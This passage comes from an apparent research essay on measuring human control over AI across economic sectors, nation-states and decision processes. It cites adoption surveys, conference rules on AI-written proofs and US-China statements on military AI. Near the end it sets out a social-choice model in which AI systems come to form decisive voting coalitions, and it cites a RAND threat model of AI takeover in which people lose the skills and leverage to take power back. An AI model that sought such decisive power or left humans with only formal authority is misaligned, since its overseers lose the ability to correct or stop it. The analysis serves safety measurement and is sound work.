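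Coders can see even less of how people use downloaded copies of open models. Suppose half of a model's use is through its developer's own service, where coders rate human control at 0.7, and half is through downloaded copies, where they would rate it at 0.3. The average is 0.5. If copies grow to three-quarters of use, the average falls to 0.4, but a score that covers only the developer's service stays at 0.7. A developer could even raise that score by closing its worst-supervised service and releasing the model's weights.

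Competition can lower control at every firm without changing how the firms rank. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of the revised commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on terms they can verify.

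Suppose all four firms scored 0.6 for willingness to stop, and all fell to 0.5. Each could truthfully tell its customers that it was no worse than its rivals. Absolute scores would record the declines, which is a good reason to publish them alongside any ranking. But they would not show whether the four boards changed their minds independently or each gave way because it expected the others to.

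## Scoring economic sectors

A sector's score can fall when rival firms all cut back on supervision, a decline that a ranking of firms would not show. The sector score also covers people who never chose to use AI, such as reviewers who have to read what others produce with it.

Coders would rate who makes the sector's consequential decisions, whether people could take the work back from AI, and whether the sector still answers to those it serves. The questions might look like this:

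| Question | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the consequential decisions? | AI makes nearly all of them | AI and people make about half each | People make nearly all of them |
| Could people take the work back within a year? | No, too few people still have the skills | Only the most urgent work | Yes, at a cost the sector could bear |
| Does the sector answer to those it serves? | Complaints and customers' choices change nothing | They sometimes bring changes, slowly | They regularly bring changes |

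A decision is consequential if a mistake could cost someone money, health, liberty or a job. Coders also need a rule for weighing decisions against each other. Suppose AI decides 95 loan applications for $1,000 each and people decide five for $1 million each. AI has made 95 per cent of the decisions, but those decisions cover less than 2 per cent of the money. The index should include both figures, because a small loan may matter a lot to the person who needs it.

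### Economic signs of lost control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Both are good starting points, but neither has a settled definition. For example, a retailer's AI purchasing agent might need approval only for orders above $5,000 and place 1,000 orders of $4,000 each in one month. If nobody looked at the orders but a manager set the monthly budget, the unsupervised spending is either $4 million or zero, depending on whether setting a budget counts as supervision. Coders could count spending as supervised only if someone reviews it in time to cancel it, and record separately whether a person has capped the total.

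Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure AI's share of GDP as a category distinct from labour and capital. In the United States, labour's share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so a large fall would be striking. But national accounts would record an AI system's earnings mostly as its owner's profits. Even a perfect figure would not show whether the owner directed the system closely or left it alone.

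Whether people could take the work back from AI depends on who still knows how to do it. Kulveit and colleagues warn of "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Hiring shows early signs of this. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but less hiring, based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before.

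An index that counted layoffs would miss a decline caused by reduced hiring. Suppose a sector has 10,000 skilled workers, loses 5 per cent of them each year and normally hires 500 replacements. If it starts hiring only 250 a year, it will have about 8,000 workers after ten years without laying anyone off. Most of the missing 2,000 would have been in the first decade of their careers, so the shortage of experienced workers would come later.

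To judge whom a sector answers to, coders could look at where its revenue comes from. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, which gives most businesses a reason to care what people want. A sector that sold mainly to other firms' AI systems would have less reason to care, even if it kept all its human staff.

### Industries, occupations and tasks

A lawyer at a bank might have Claude write a script to find missing clauses in contracts. Her work belongs to finance if the index sorts by industry code, to law if it sorts by occupation, and to software if it sorts by task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts a similar case under law.

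*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American workers, shows that the choice of unit can change the result a great deal. About 5,000 people took part in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation and ticked the ones they do, then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. In about one in six detailed occupations, more than 70 per cent of workers use it, but no detailed task has a usage rate as high as 70 per cent.

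These findings are compatible because a worker counts towards her occupation's adoption rate if she uses AI for any task. If ten workers have the same ten tasks and each uses AI for a different one, adoption is 100 per cent for the occupation and 10 per cent for each task.

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task measures built from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft conversation logs, and every pairwise correlation among the four was below 0.4. They attribute much of the disagreement to software that classifies conversations without knowing the user's occupation. For example, it puts more than 15 per cent of OpenAI conversations under editing written materials, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that list this task. Most people who edit do it as part of something else, such as preparing a legal document. A sector score built from these logs could therefore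 record changes in law firms as changes in publishing.

Industry is usually a better unit than occupation or task for scoring human control, because a regulator or trade body can often act on an industry's low score, while nobody governs a task such as editing. The index can still use occupations and tasks as units of observation, and it should publish which ones it counted.

### What the adoption figures measure

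Official American figures on AI use count businesses. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a supplement to the survey behind those figures covering November to January, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, such as marketing or IT. These firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23 per cent of firms, which accounted for 41 per cent of employment. Some workers did so without their firm having formally adopted AI.

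The share is higher when researchers ask workers instead. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of Bick and colleagues' results, reports that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 per cent. The surveys cover different groups, but part of the gap may come from managers who do not know that their staff use AI. For a coder, that possibility is more worrying than the size of either figure, because managers cannot supervise AI use they do not know about.

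The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The broader question may explain some of the rise in reported AI use after that date. When researchers reword a question in an index, they should have some of their coders answer both versions for a year.

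In the June edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rates how much each conversation leaves to the AI's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more of the same kind of work in Claude Code. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. If a sector's workers switched from the chat and office products to Claude Code, the sector's score for AI autonomy would rise even though its work had not changed.

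The index covers only Anthropic's users, and it covers some occupations much better than others. About 9,700 people answered its first survey and had enough recent sessions for Anthropic to analyse. Roughly 30 per cent of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees.

The Human Agency Scale sounds closest to human control. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scale, which was devised at Stanford University. It runs from H1, where an AI agent does a task entirely on its own, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated how much collaboration their tasks would need, and 52 AI experts rated how much was technically necessary. The two groups gave the same level for only 27 per cent of the 844 tasks. For 47.5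 per cent, the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary.

The experts' ratings, like Google DeepMind's 88 per cent figure, measure how much AI depends on people, so they become outdated quickly. In early 2025, experts put only two of the 104 occupations mainly at H5, including mathematician. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. Mathematicians might still have as much control over their field as before, but the old rating cannot show whether they do. The workers' ratings stay useful for longer because they partly reflect how much human involvement workers want. If coders later found less involvement than workers had wanted, that would be some evidence of lost control.

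### Adoption is not loss of control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures ignore that a tool can give its user more power, as a piano does for someone who could never sing all the notes. If AI wrote all code, people would not necessarily be disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the difference between helping people and displacing their influence as an open research question.

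Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions suggests that people can delegate much of the work while keeping the decisions they care about. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to build and other planning matters, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to build it. Experts delegated more than novices, with a prompt typically leading to 12 actions by Claude for an expert and five for a novice. Yet sessions rated intermediate or above reached verified success about twice as often as novices' sessions. A measure that treated delegation as loss of control would score experts as having the least control. However, Claude inferred both expertise and success from the transcripts, and the study excluded sessions with no person present, where control is most in doubt.

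It is also not enough to separate automation, where AI does a task for someone, from augmentation, where AI helps her do it. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) gives automated use full weight and augmenting use half weight when it estimates how exposed an occupation is to AI. An occupation with half its work automated would therefore score 0.5, the same as one where AI helped with all of the work. This weighting may be reasonable for predicting effects on jobs, but it is little help in measuring control. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 per cent of firms using AI use it only to augment tasks, and that only 2 per cent of firms had AI-related job cuts. But a manager can truthfully say that AI assists her staff even if they accept everything it suggests.

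Coders would get better evidence by asking people to say what they want or expect before the AI starts. A coder could have a sample of designers write down the result they want, then check how close they get. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* distinguishes artists from curators, and someone who can only choose the best of what the AI offers is closer to a curator. Coders could also ask users to predict what the system will do in a few ordinary cases and a few odd ones.

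Another test is to withdraw the AI for a day and measure how much urgent work still gets done. If 60 per cent of workers use AI in each of two sectors, one sector might complete 85 per cent of its urgent work without it and the other only 30 per cent. People in the second sector would find it much harder to refuse a change that their AI supplier imposed. The test needs repeating because a sector can become less able to cope without AI while its adoption rate stays the same.

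Existing surveys give some evidence of whether a sector could take work back from AI. No task in Bick and colleagues' survey reached 70 per cent adoption, so at least 30 per cent of the workers who do each task were not regularly using generative AI for it. Those workers could teach the others if the sector had to take the work back. The index should therefore flag tasks that almost nobody does without AI any more, even if overall adoption has stopped rising.

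Interviews can explain such figures, but coders should be careful with answers about how much control people feel they have. In Anthropic's survey, people who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. Their optimism may be accurate, or it may reflect that they are the people best placed to benefit.

### Theoretical computer science

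Kulveit and colleagues call for measures of human influence over research and the wider economy. Academic theoretical computer science, which uses proofs to study what computers can and cannot do efficiently, is small enough to examine closely. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of its leading conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone would study it.

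STOC's previous two editions drew about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and the conference's public list shows 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, the number of reviews has risen from about 2,400 to about 5,000. People outside theoretical computer science are running short of attention too. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents write.

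STOC now limits each author to five papers and makes submissions public under their authors' names. Reviewers and authors may both use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. Authors must explain their work in a 20- to 30-minute video. The *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear and present in person, although AI may help with the slides. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and a reviewer may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

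A month before the deadline, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs were yet understood by any human. He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but who could also imagine a wonderful future for people with creative ideas that AI helps to check and carry out.

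A coder might give the field a 3 for who makes the decisions. AI now produces many of the proofs, but researchers still choose what to publish, and STOC tells reviewers to use AI to support their judgement, not replace it. A 2 seems fair for taking the work back. Theorists could immediately return to older methods, but they could not yet build on many of the new proofs without AI. A stricter coder might give a 1. Another might want to wait a year before scoring, because people had barely started reading the proofs.

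The field deserves at least a 3 for answering to its own members. STOC's 99-member programme committee voted for the new rules after long debate and calls them experiments. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) are asking researchers how FOCS, another leading conference, should change. Students and others who rely on the field have less say, so coders should ask about them separately.

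The doubling of submissions should not lower the score by itself, because some of the extra papers may be good work that people understand and could not have finished before. The score should depend on the share of authors who cannot explain their own results, which nobody has published. STOC will keep the videos private, but it could ask reviewers to rate a random 100 and publish how many authors failed. If 20 failed, the estimate would be 20 per cent, with an uncertainty of about 4 points. A live interview would be more reliable, because an author can rehearse a talk without being able to answer questions about it.

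Even then, the first count could not show a decline, because nobody knows how many authors would have failed in 2020. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, observes that the pressure to publish many small papers is older than AI. He also reports that a group of theory faculty recommended that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether she understands them. If many departments followed this advice, authors would have less reason to submit papers they cannot explain, and the field's score might recover even if the technology stayed the same.

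No score for a model would record any of this, since the model is the same whether or not the author understands the proof. A score for OpenAI would show who could have stopped the October release, but authors can use several companies' models, and no developer decides how many papers a conference receives. Scores for deployments might even rise, since each author can prove more with the tool than she could before, and the problem appears only when all the papers reach the same reviewers.

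### Marks for the sector

| Test | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | Some sectors have a regulator or committee that can set rules, but others have nobody |
| Boundary | 1 | Coders need a published rule for sorting industries, occupations and tasks |
| Persistence | 2 | Most sectors outlast the firms and products in them |
| Evidence | 1 | Regular surveys measure adoption, so coders need further tests of control |
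| Differences | Blank | Workers in the same occupation vary widely in how they use AI, so the designer needs trial scores |
| Shared coders | 1 | Few specialists know two sectors well |
| Combination | 1 | Employment could serve as a weight, but it leaves out unpaid activity |

### Effects that cross or escape the sector

Kulveit and colleagues argue that repairing one part of society can weaken another. Suppose AI replaces most of the workers in banking, and the government taxes the banks' profits to support those workers. Banking might then look as responsive as before, since the former workers could still spend money as customers. But they would now depend on the government for that money, and the government would depend less on taxes from their work. Coders who rated only banking would have no reason to record either change.

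A loss of skills in one sector can also affect other sectors that rely on it for training. If universities taught fewer people to check a proof unaided, security companies might find ten years later that they could not hire anyone to check the mathematics behind their products. Their scores would fall only then, long after the decisions that caused the shortage. Coders could record which other sectors each sector relies on for skilled people.

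Scoring by sector can also miss some of the work of firms that span several sectors. An industry code normally describes a firm's main business, so OpenAI would count as a technology company. But in October it also became one of the largest producers of new mathematics, which coders who looked only at universities would have missed. Splitting such a firm by activity would record its work in each sector, but the same executives may still make the decisions for both parts.

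Much of what people do has no industry code. Anthropic classifies about 35 per cent of chat and office-product conversations as personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends, when people turn more to emotional support and medical questions. Business surveys leave out this personal use, and surveys of work exclude it by design. A parent who lets an AI system settle most questions about her child's upbringing is using it for consequential decisions, but no employer, customer or regulator will have a record of them.

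## Scoring nation-states

A country's score can include that parent, because national law covers homes as well as workplaces. States also have powers that firms and trade bodies lack. A legislature can ban an AI system, and a court can strike down one already in use, as South Africa's High Court did with the automated vetting of grant applicants.

Countries are also the easiest unit to start with. Most keep the same borders for decades, and V-Dem has shown that a project can find several coders for nearly every country. V-Dem also has comparable scores going back to 1900 for most countries, which no index of AI firms could have. Coders can use that history to avoid blaming AI for older problems. If a government started ignoring its courts in 2012, the courts' failure to restrain its use of AI in 2026 is part of a longer decline.

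V-Dem's coders already rate how often governments obey high court rulings they dislike, and how likely a legislature is to investigate wrongdoing by the executive. An AI index could use these scores and have its own coders answer only the questions about AI, but it could then end up measuring little besides democracy. If national scores for human control correlated at 0.95 with V-Dem's democracy scores, democracy would account for about 90 per cent of the variation (0.95² ≈ 0.90), and much of the rest might be coding error.

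### What coders would rate

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect what governments do. Coders would also need to know whether the state can stop a system. The questions might look like this:

| Question | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a public body have the legal power to halt an AI system? | No | Only in some fields, or after long proceedings | Yes, within days, for public and private systems |
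| Could it use that power? | It doesn't know which systems are in use | It can act on complaints | It inspects systems unprompted and has stopped some |
| Do judges and ministers make up their own minds? | They routinely adopt AI drafts unread | They check the drafts in serious cases | They can give their own reasons for every decision |
| How many people could refuse an order to use force? | A few at the top | Some officers, at a cost to their careers | Many, at several ranks, with legal protection |
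| Can citizens change how the government uses AI? | Votes and lawsuits change nothing | They sometimes bring changes, slowly | They regularly bring changes |

The first two questions need separate answers because a country may lack the capacity to use a legal power it has. Suppose a regulator can halt any of 3,000 registered AI systems but has only 12 inspectors, who work in pairs and need two weeks for each system. In a working year of 46 weeks, they can inspect 138 systems, so inspecting all of them once would take almost 22 years. A coder might give this country a 4 for legal power and a 1 for capacity, and an average of 2.5 would hide the gap between them.

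The question about force comes from an old restraint on governments, the ability of soldiers and police officers to refuse orders. A crackdown that needs 10,000 officers may fail if enough of them refuse, but one that needs only 50 people to operate AI systems is harder to resist from within, even if a person approves every step.

A one-party state could get full marks for halting AI systems and a 0 on the last question. Its rulers would have firm control over AI, but its citizens would have very little control over the rulers or the AI. The index should therefore publish at least two national scores, one for the government's control over AI and one for citizens' control over how the government uses it.

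### What the existing country indices measure

Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, sorts nine indexes by whether they cover AI development and adoption, AI governance, or both. Three of the best-known ones have these current editions:

| | Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Government AI Readiness Index | Global Index on Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Stanford University | Oxford Insights | Global Center on AI Governance |
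| Newest edition | November 2025 | 2025 | July 2026 |
| Countries | 36 | 195 | 135 |
| Main subject | How active a country's AI research and industry are | How well a government can use AI to benefit the public | How well a country protects people's rights as AI spreads |

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures countries' AI capacity. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a streamlined set of indicators with data up to 2024, and *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* (AI Spectrum India) reports that the set was cut from 42 indicators to 23. The older set included patents, private investment and supercomputers, and measured "responsible AI" only by counting submissions on the subject to six academic conferences. A country could do very well on that count even if its own agencies had no way to stop the AI they used.

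Even capacity is hard to agree on. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives Stanford's scores as 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China, a gap of 41.65 points. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports a gap of 19.96 for the same year, 2024, in a Chinese state research institute's index of 46 countries. The two scales differ, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but a reader of only one index would get a very different impression of how far apart the two countries are than a reader of only the other. Stanford at least lets users change the weights and see how the results change.

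Oxford Insights' index covers more of government. Credit Libanais, a bank that summarises it, lists 69 indicators in six groups, including policy capacity, governance, infrastructure and public-sector adoption. The governance group covers whether a government has clear principles for how people develop and adopt AI. The public-sector adoption score could easily rise while human control over AI falls. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that China came sixth in the index, with 75.55 out of 100.

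The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to measuring control. More than 150 researchers collected and checked evidence for its second edition and found that laws, strategies and international commitments were spreading faster than enforcement and transparency, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Puerta Pereira had criticised the first edition for measuring stated commitments and policies instead of actual AI deployment, and for relying on self-reported data. The second edition's finding about enforcement is more useful to a coder, but a country's enforcement agency may never overrule an AI system.

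The Center for AI and Digital Policy's index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), ranks policies and practices in 80 countries. It scores each country on 12 questions, giving one point for a yes and half a point for a partial yes. This method is simple and easy to check, but many losses of control would be too small to turn a yes into a partial yes.

None of these indices was designed to measure human control, so leaving it out is not a flaw. The risk is that a minister will cite a high rank as proof that people control AI.

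### "Always under human control"

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

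Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he spoke of launching a "major military operation". The first version covers a drone choosing which truck to follow, but the last probably doesn't. Without a text of the agreement, coders can't tell which version the leaders agreed to.

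The two countries have put other commitments in writing. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports a White House statement that the two presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's September visit to Washington, including a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These would help officials talk to each other, but they don't limit what either country's military may do with AI.

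Coders could rate how firmly a government has committed itself on a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: no commitment
- 1: an official's spoken account of one
- 2: a published statement
- 3: a binding rule
- 4: a binding rule that names who must approve a decision and who checks that they did

The Shenzhen agreement on military AI would get a 1, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons would get a 2. Neither rating is evidence of actual control. To score actual control, coders would need to know who can refuse a target, how long that person has to decide, and whether anyone has ever refused. Armed forces rarely publish this information, so the score would often need a wide uncertainty range.

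A state can also commit to less than its wording suggests. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. China can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons that would exempt the vast majority of those a military might want to build. The American wording is loose too, since an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds still counts as "involved".

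An index that mixed declared and actual control could rise while people were losing control. Suppose a country's score for declared control goes from 0.4 to 0.8 after a summit, while actual control slips from 0.6 to 0.5. The average rises from 0.50 to 0.65. If the index reports the two scores separately, readers can see that the government now promises more than it delivers. Actual control can also exceed declared control. An army may have strict habits of human approval that it has never announced, perhaps because it doesn't want an enemy to know how long its decisions take.

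### What a national average conceals

In *Scaling Down*, Snyder (2001) argues that political scientists rely too much on national averages, which can lead them to misclassify countries whose regions differ widely. He recommends comparing regions within a country. Two regions under the same national laws have more in common than two countries do, so it is easier to find out why they differ. But regions copy each other, so ten regions may not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

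A national score can miss large changes within a country. *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grumbach, 2022) presents a State Democracy Index that scores the 50 US states on electoral democracy from 2000 to 2018. The index uses 51 indicators from records and surveys, such as how long people wait to vote and how far district boundaries favour one party. A statistical model combines them, giving more weight to indicators that tend to vary together. North Carolina and Wisconsin were among the most democratic states in 2000 and close to the bottom by 2018, while Illinois and Vermont moved from the middle to near the top. These changes would partly have cancelled out in a national average.

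Grumbach then looked for causes by comparing score changes in states where party control shifted with those in other states, a method called difference-in-differences. Republican control of state government lowered scores considerably, while polarisation, party competition and demographic change made little difference. He could not have made this comparison with a single score for the country. But he suspects that the underlying cause is national and lies in the interests of the groups that make up each party's coalition. Scores for small places can therefore show where control fell even when the cause lies elsewhere. Like any index, Grumbach's depends on his choice of indicators, and another researcher might rank the states differently.

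Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, may soon allow a similar comparison for AI. By January 2027, 44 state programmes must recheck whether millions of people still qualify, under new federal criteria. Mello and Nagireddy (2026), in *Roles for AI in Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements*, report that six agencies have decided to use AI tools for this and 21 states are considering it. Suppose the share of refusals overturned on appeal rose from 4 to 9 per cent in the states that use AI, and from 4 to 6 per cent in the others. The difference would be

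(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 percentage points.

This would suggest that the tools led to more wrongful refusals, if the two groups of states would otherwise have changed in the same way. Because so few states use AI, one unusual state could produce the whole difference. But a single national score for benefits decisions would combine all the states, so nobody would think to look for a difference between them.

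V-Dem shows such differences with less work than scoring every region would take. It asks coders whether officials respect civil liberties more in some parts of the country than in others, and what kinds of area do better or worse. It also asks what percentage of the population lives where respect is significantly weaker than the national average, and whether local elections are equally free and fair everywhere. An AI index could include a question on what percentage of people live where it is much harder to challenge an automated decision. The answer would show users that a national score of 0.6 doesn't describe everyone, but it wouldn't identify the regions. If it stayed at 25 per cent for five years, users couldn't tell whether the same people had been badly off throughout or the problem had moved from one region to another.

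Agencies can differ in human control as much as regions do. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* assesses how well prepared central governments are to use AI, but a central government includes both a tax office, whose decisions people can appeal, and an intelligence service, whose decisions they usually can't. Coders could name the agencies with the most and the least human control and rate each, adding only two ratings to a country's survey.

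### Marks for the nation-state

The country does well on the scoring sheet, partly because the tests came from V-Dem's rules for countries.

| Test | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | A coder can name a legislature, court or regulator that can stop a system |
| Boundary | 2 | V-Dem publishes rules for what counts as a country |
| Persistence | 2 | Most countries outlast the firms and products they regulate |
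| Evidence | 1 | Laws are public, but police and armed forces conceal much of their use of AI |
| Differences | Blank | Regions and agencies vary, so the designer needs trial scores for several of each |
| Shared coders | 1 | V-Dem has shown how to recruit country experts, but few of them know how governments use AI |
| Combination | 1 | Population could serve as a weight, but the same firm's systems affect many countries |

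### Control that lies abroad

A government can usually forbid its agencies to use a foreign model, but it can't correct the model and may not be able to make the supplier keep offering it. Suppose a country makes most of its benefits decisions with one foreign model. A minister can legally switch it off tomorrow, which deserves a 4 for legal power. But if switching it off would delay payments to two million families, she probably won't, and the supplier can take advantage of that when the contract comes up for renewal.

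Coders should therefore ask whether the country could carry on if the supplier withdrew, as well as whether it could stop using the system. The answers may differ for different parts of an AI system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) divides AI sovereignty into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. A country that trains its own models may still need foreign chips to run them. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, yet the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip in them, according to AI News. Depending on foreign chips is usually less urgent than depending on a foreign model, because installed chips keep working if deliveries stop, while a supplier could cut off access to a model within hours.

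Governments use these dependencies against each other. Bessent says that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced one China can buy under licence. In November, the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict the chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. China can apply pressure through its export controls on rare earths. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that China had suspended these controls until November 2026. A score for China based only on Chinese law and institutions would omit Washington's decisions about which systems Chinese officials can run.

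Rented computing power also makes it unclear which country's score should change. If a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country, that country can close the data centre, the US government can tighten its rules, and the Chinese government can regulate the company. The index's coders in all three countries might credit their own government with control, or each might assume that another government had control. The index could assign each system to the country where the people it affects live, and record separately which governments and firms can stop the system.

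One decision can change many countries' scores. When the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems this year, the delay applied in all 27 member states, so coders scoring each country separately could record one decision as 27 setbacks. The same problem arises when a firm changes its product in 100 countries on the same day.

Rivalry between states is harder to record because there may be no common law or supplier to point to. Bessent says competition over AI will not affect the agreement on military decisions, but he also calls America's technological lead its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). If two rival armies each cut the time their officers have to review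 a target from five minutes to one, because each believed the other already had, both scores would fall without showing the common cause, as with rival firms. Neither army would go back to five minutes unless it trusted the other to do the same.

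## Scoring decision processes or relationships instead

When two rival armies both cut their officers' review time, their rivalry is the cause. Two recent proposals use units of analysis other than single organisations and countries. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, examine decision processes and ask who can settle the result. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, aim to measure how much power one actor has over another.

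### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux, of the research institution RAND, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because the coalition would still be decisive if one of them left.

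Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Suppose the committee has three humans and two AI systems, each with a vote, and then an AI system takes the place of one human. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so there are ten minimal coalitions both before and after:

| Members of the minimal coalition | Before: 3 humans, 2 AI systems | After: 2 humans, 3 AI systems |
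|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 1 | 0 |
| Two humans and one AI system | 6 | 3 |
| One human and two AI systems | 3 | 6 |
| Three AI systems | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, and the average number of humans per coalition falls only from 1.8 to 1.2. But the humans can no longer pass a motion on their own, and the AI systems now can. Coders should report the all-human and all-AI coalitions separately, since the average makes the change look modest.

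In the model, people can lose influence in three ways. Human disenfranchisement reduces the number of people in decision-making roles, AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power, and agenda control lets AI shape the options that people choose from. The swap on the committee combines the first two, but either is enough alone. For example, if the original committee kept all three humans and added a third AI system, a motion would need four of six votes, and the humans could no longer pass one by themselves.

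For high-stakes fields such as military applications, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. If the committee of two humans and three AI systems required at least one human vote for every motion, the all-AI coalition would no longer be decisive. The two humans could block any motion by voting against it, but they still couldn't pass one without an AI system's vote. An index therefore needs separate questions about whether humans can stop decisions and whether they can direct them.

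The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might not recover from it. The AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly. But a coder would need to know who belongs to the coalition before treating it as a warning, because a committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition. That coalition contains all the members, so every human on the committee has a veto.

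### What a count of votes misses

At the benefits agency, where the model rejects applications unless a caseworker objects within a day, the caseworker keeps the formal power to decide even after the agency stops checking most rejections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises a similar possibility, that humanity as a whole could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have and how many tasks the AI's authority covers. To measure these, coders would need the same logs and trials that they need to score deployments.

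AI systems built on the same model may also vote alike. Suppose each member of the committee with three humans and two AI systems is equally likely to vote for or against a motion. If all five vote independently, each member's vote changes the result 37.5 per cent of the time. If the AI systems always vote together, their joint vote changes the result 75 per cent of the time. Each human's vote then changes it only 25 per cent of the time, so the humans have lost influence even though they still hold three of the five seats.

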